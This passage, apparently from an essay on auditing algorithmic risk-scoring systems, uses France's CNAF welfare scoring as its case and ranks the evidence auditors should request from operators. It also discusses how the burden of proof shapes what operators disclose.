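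The code also could not show which groups get high scores, because that depends on the households being scored. La Quadrature du Net got this evidence from an internal CNAF study of all recipients in 2024, which found that people on several benefits were over-represented in the top 5 percent of scores. CNAF disputes that the study is reliable for this purpose. La Quadrature du Net argues that the top 5 percent includes nearly everyone whom the software leads staff to check, since those checks reached only about 1.9 percent of households in 2021. People on several benefits are therefore probably over-represented among those checked, but this isn't proven, because the top 2 percent may differ from the next 3 percent. Counts of the people actually checked would show whether they are.

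Access to old versions also matters. The court case began while CNAF was using a model from 2018. La Quadrature du Net asked for that model in January 2026 and had received no reply by the time of its filing. The new software has two formulas, one for the months before France began pre-filling people's income declarations and one for the months after. CNAF combines them in proportions that will change every month until March 2027, so the same household facts can produce different scores in different months.

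### What to ask for, in order

For a triage system too complex to reproduce from its code, an auditor should ask for five things, with the most valuable first.

| Request | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| 1. Logged scores, with the inputs, the date and what staff decided | Where do real people rank, and do the test answers match real ones? |
| 2. Test access to the deployed version | Does changing one detail change the score? |
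| 3. A random sample of investigated cases, with the results | Does the system miss cases that it ranks low? |
| 4. The cut-off rule, with each week's cut-off | When does a difference in scores change who gets attention? |
| 5. The version history | Which weeks or months do the findings cover? |

Logged scores come ahead of test access because they include live inputs that an outsider can't invent, and because the auditor can use them to check the test answers. They are also the most sensitive item on the list. Casper and colleagues describe arrangements that could help, although they had AI developers in mind. The auditor could work on the operator's premises, or write the analysis using mock records and have it run on the real ones. If the operator runs it, the auditor should check some of the results against records from volunteers.

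Auditors still need test access to run matched pairs, because real records seldom contain them. The auditor should insist on testing the version and settings that staff use, with enough queries to repeat each case. Checking a random sample of claims requires the most work from a welfare office, but without one nobody knows what the unchecked claims contain. A hospital can instead supply later outcomes for a random sample of its patients.

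The cut-off rule and version history rank lower because they are of little use without scores or results. But an auditor should request them at the start, since they contain no personal data and the operator has less reason to refuse. Code and documents rank below these five for a system like X's, though published code can replace test access for one like CNAF's.

How much an operator loses by refusing access depends on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur point out that if the presumption is that a system complies with the rules, the auditor has to prove otherwise, and the operator gains by releasing as little as possible. If the presumption is non-compliance, the operator has a reason to hand over evidence. They criticise New York City's rules on hiring software for requiring "statistically significant" audits without specifying the presumption. A significance test can reject the starting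 assumption but can't confirm it, so an operator who releases 50 cases and reports no significant bias has proved very little.

When an organization refuses to share information, auditors can report which conclusion the refusal prevented them from reaching. If the welfare office allows tests but withholds its weekly cut-offs, auditors can report that being a woman raised a claimant's score, and that the office withheld the figures needed to tell whether this led to more investigations of women.
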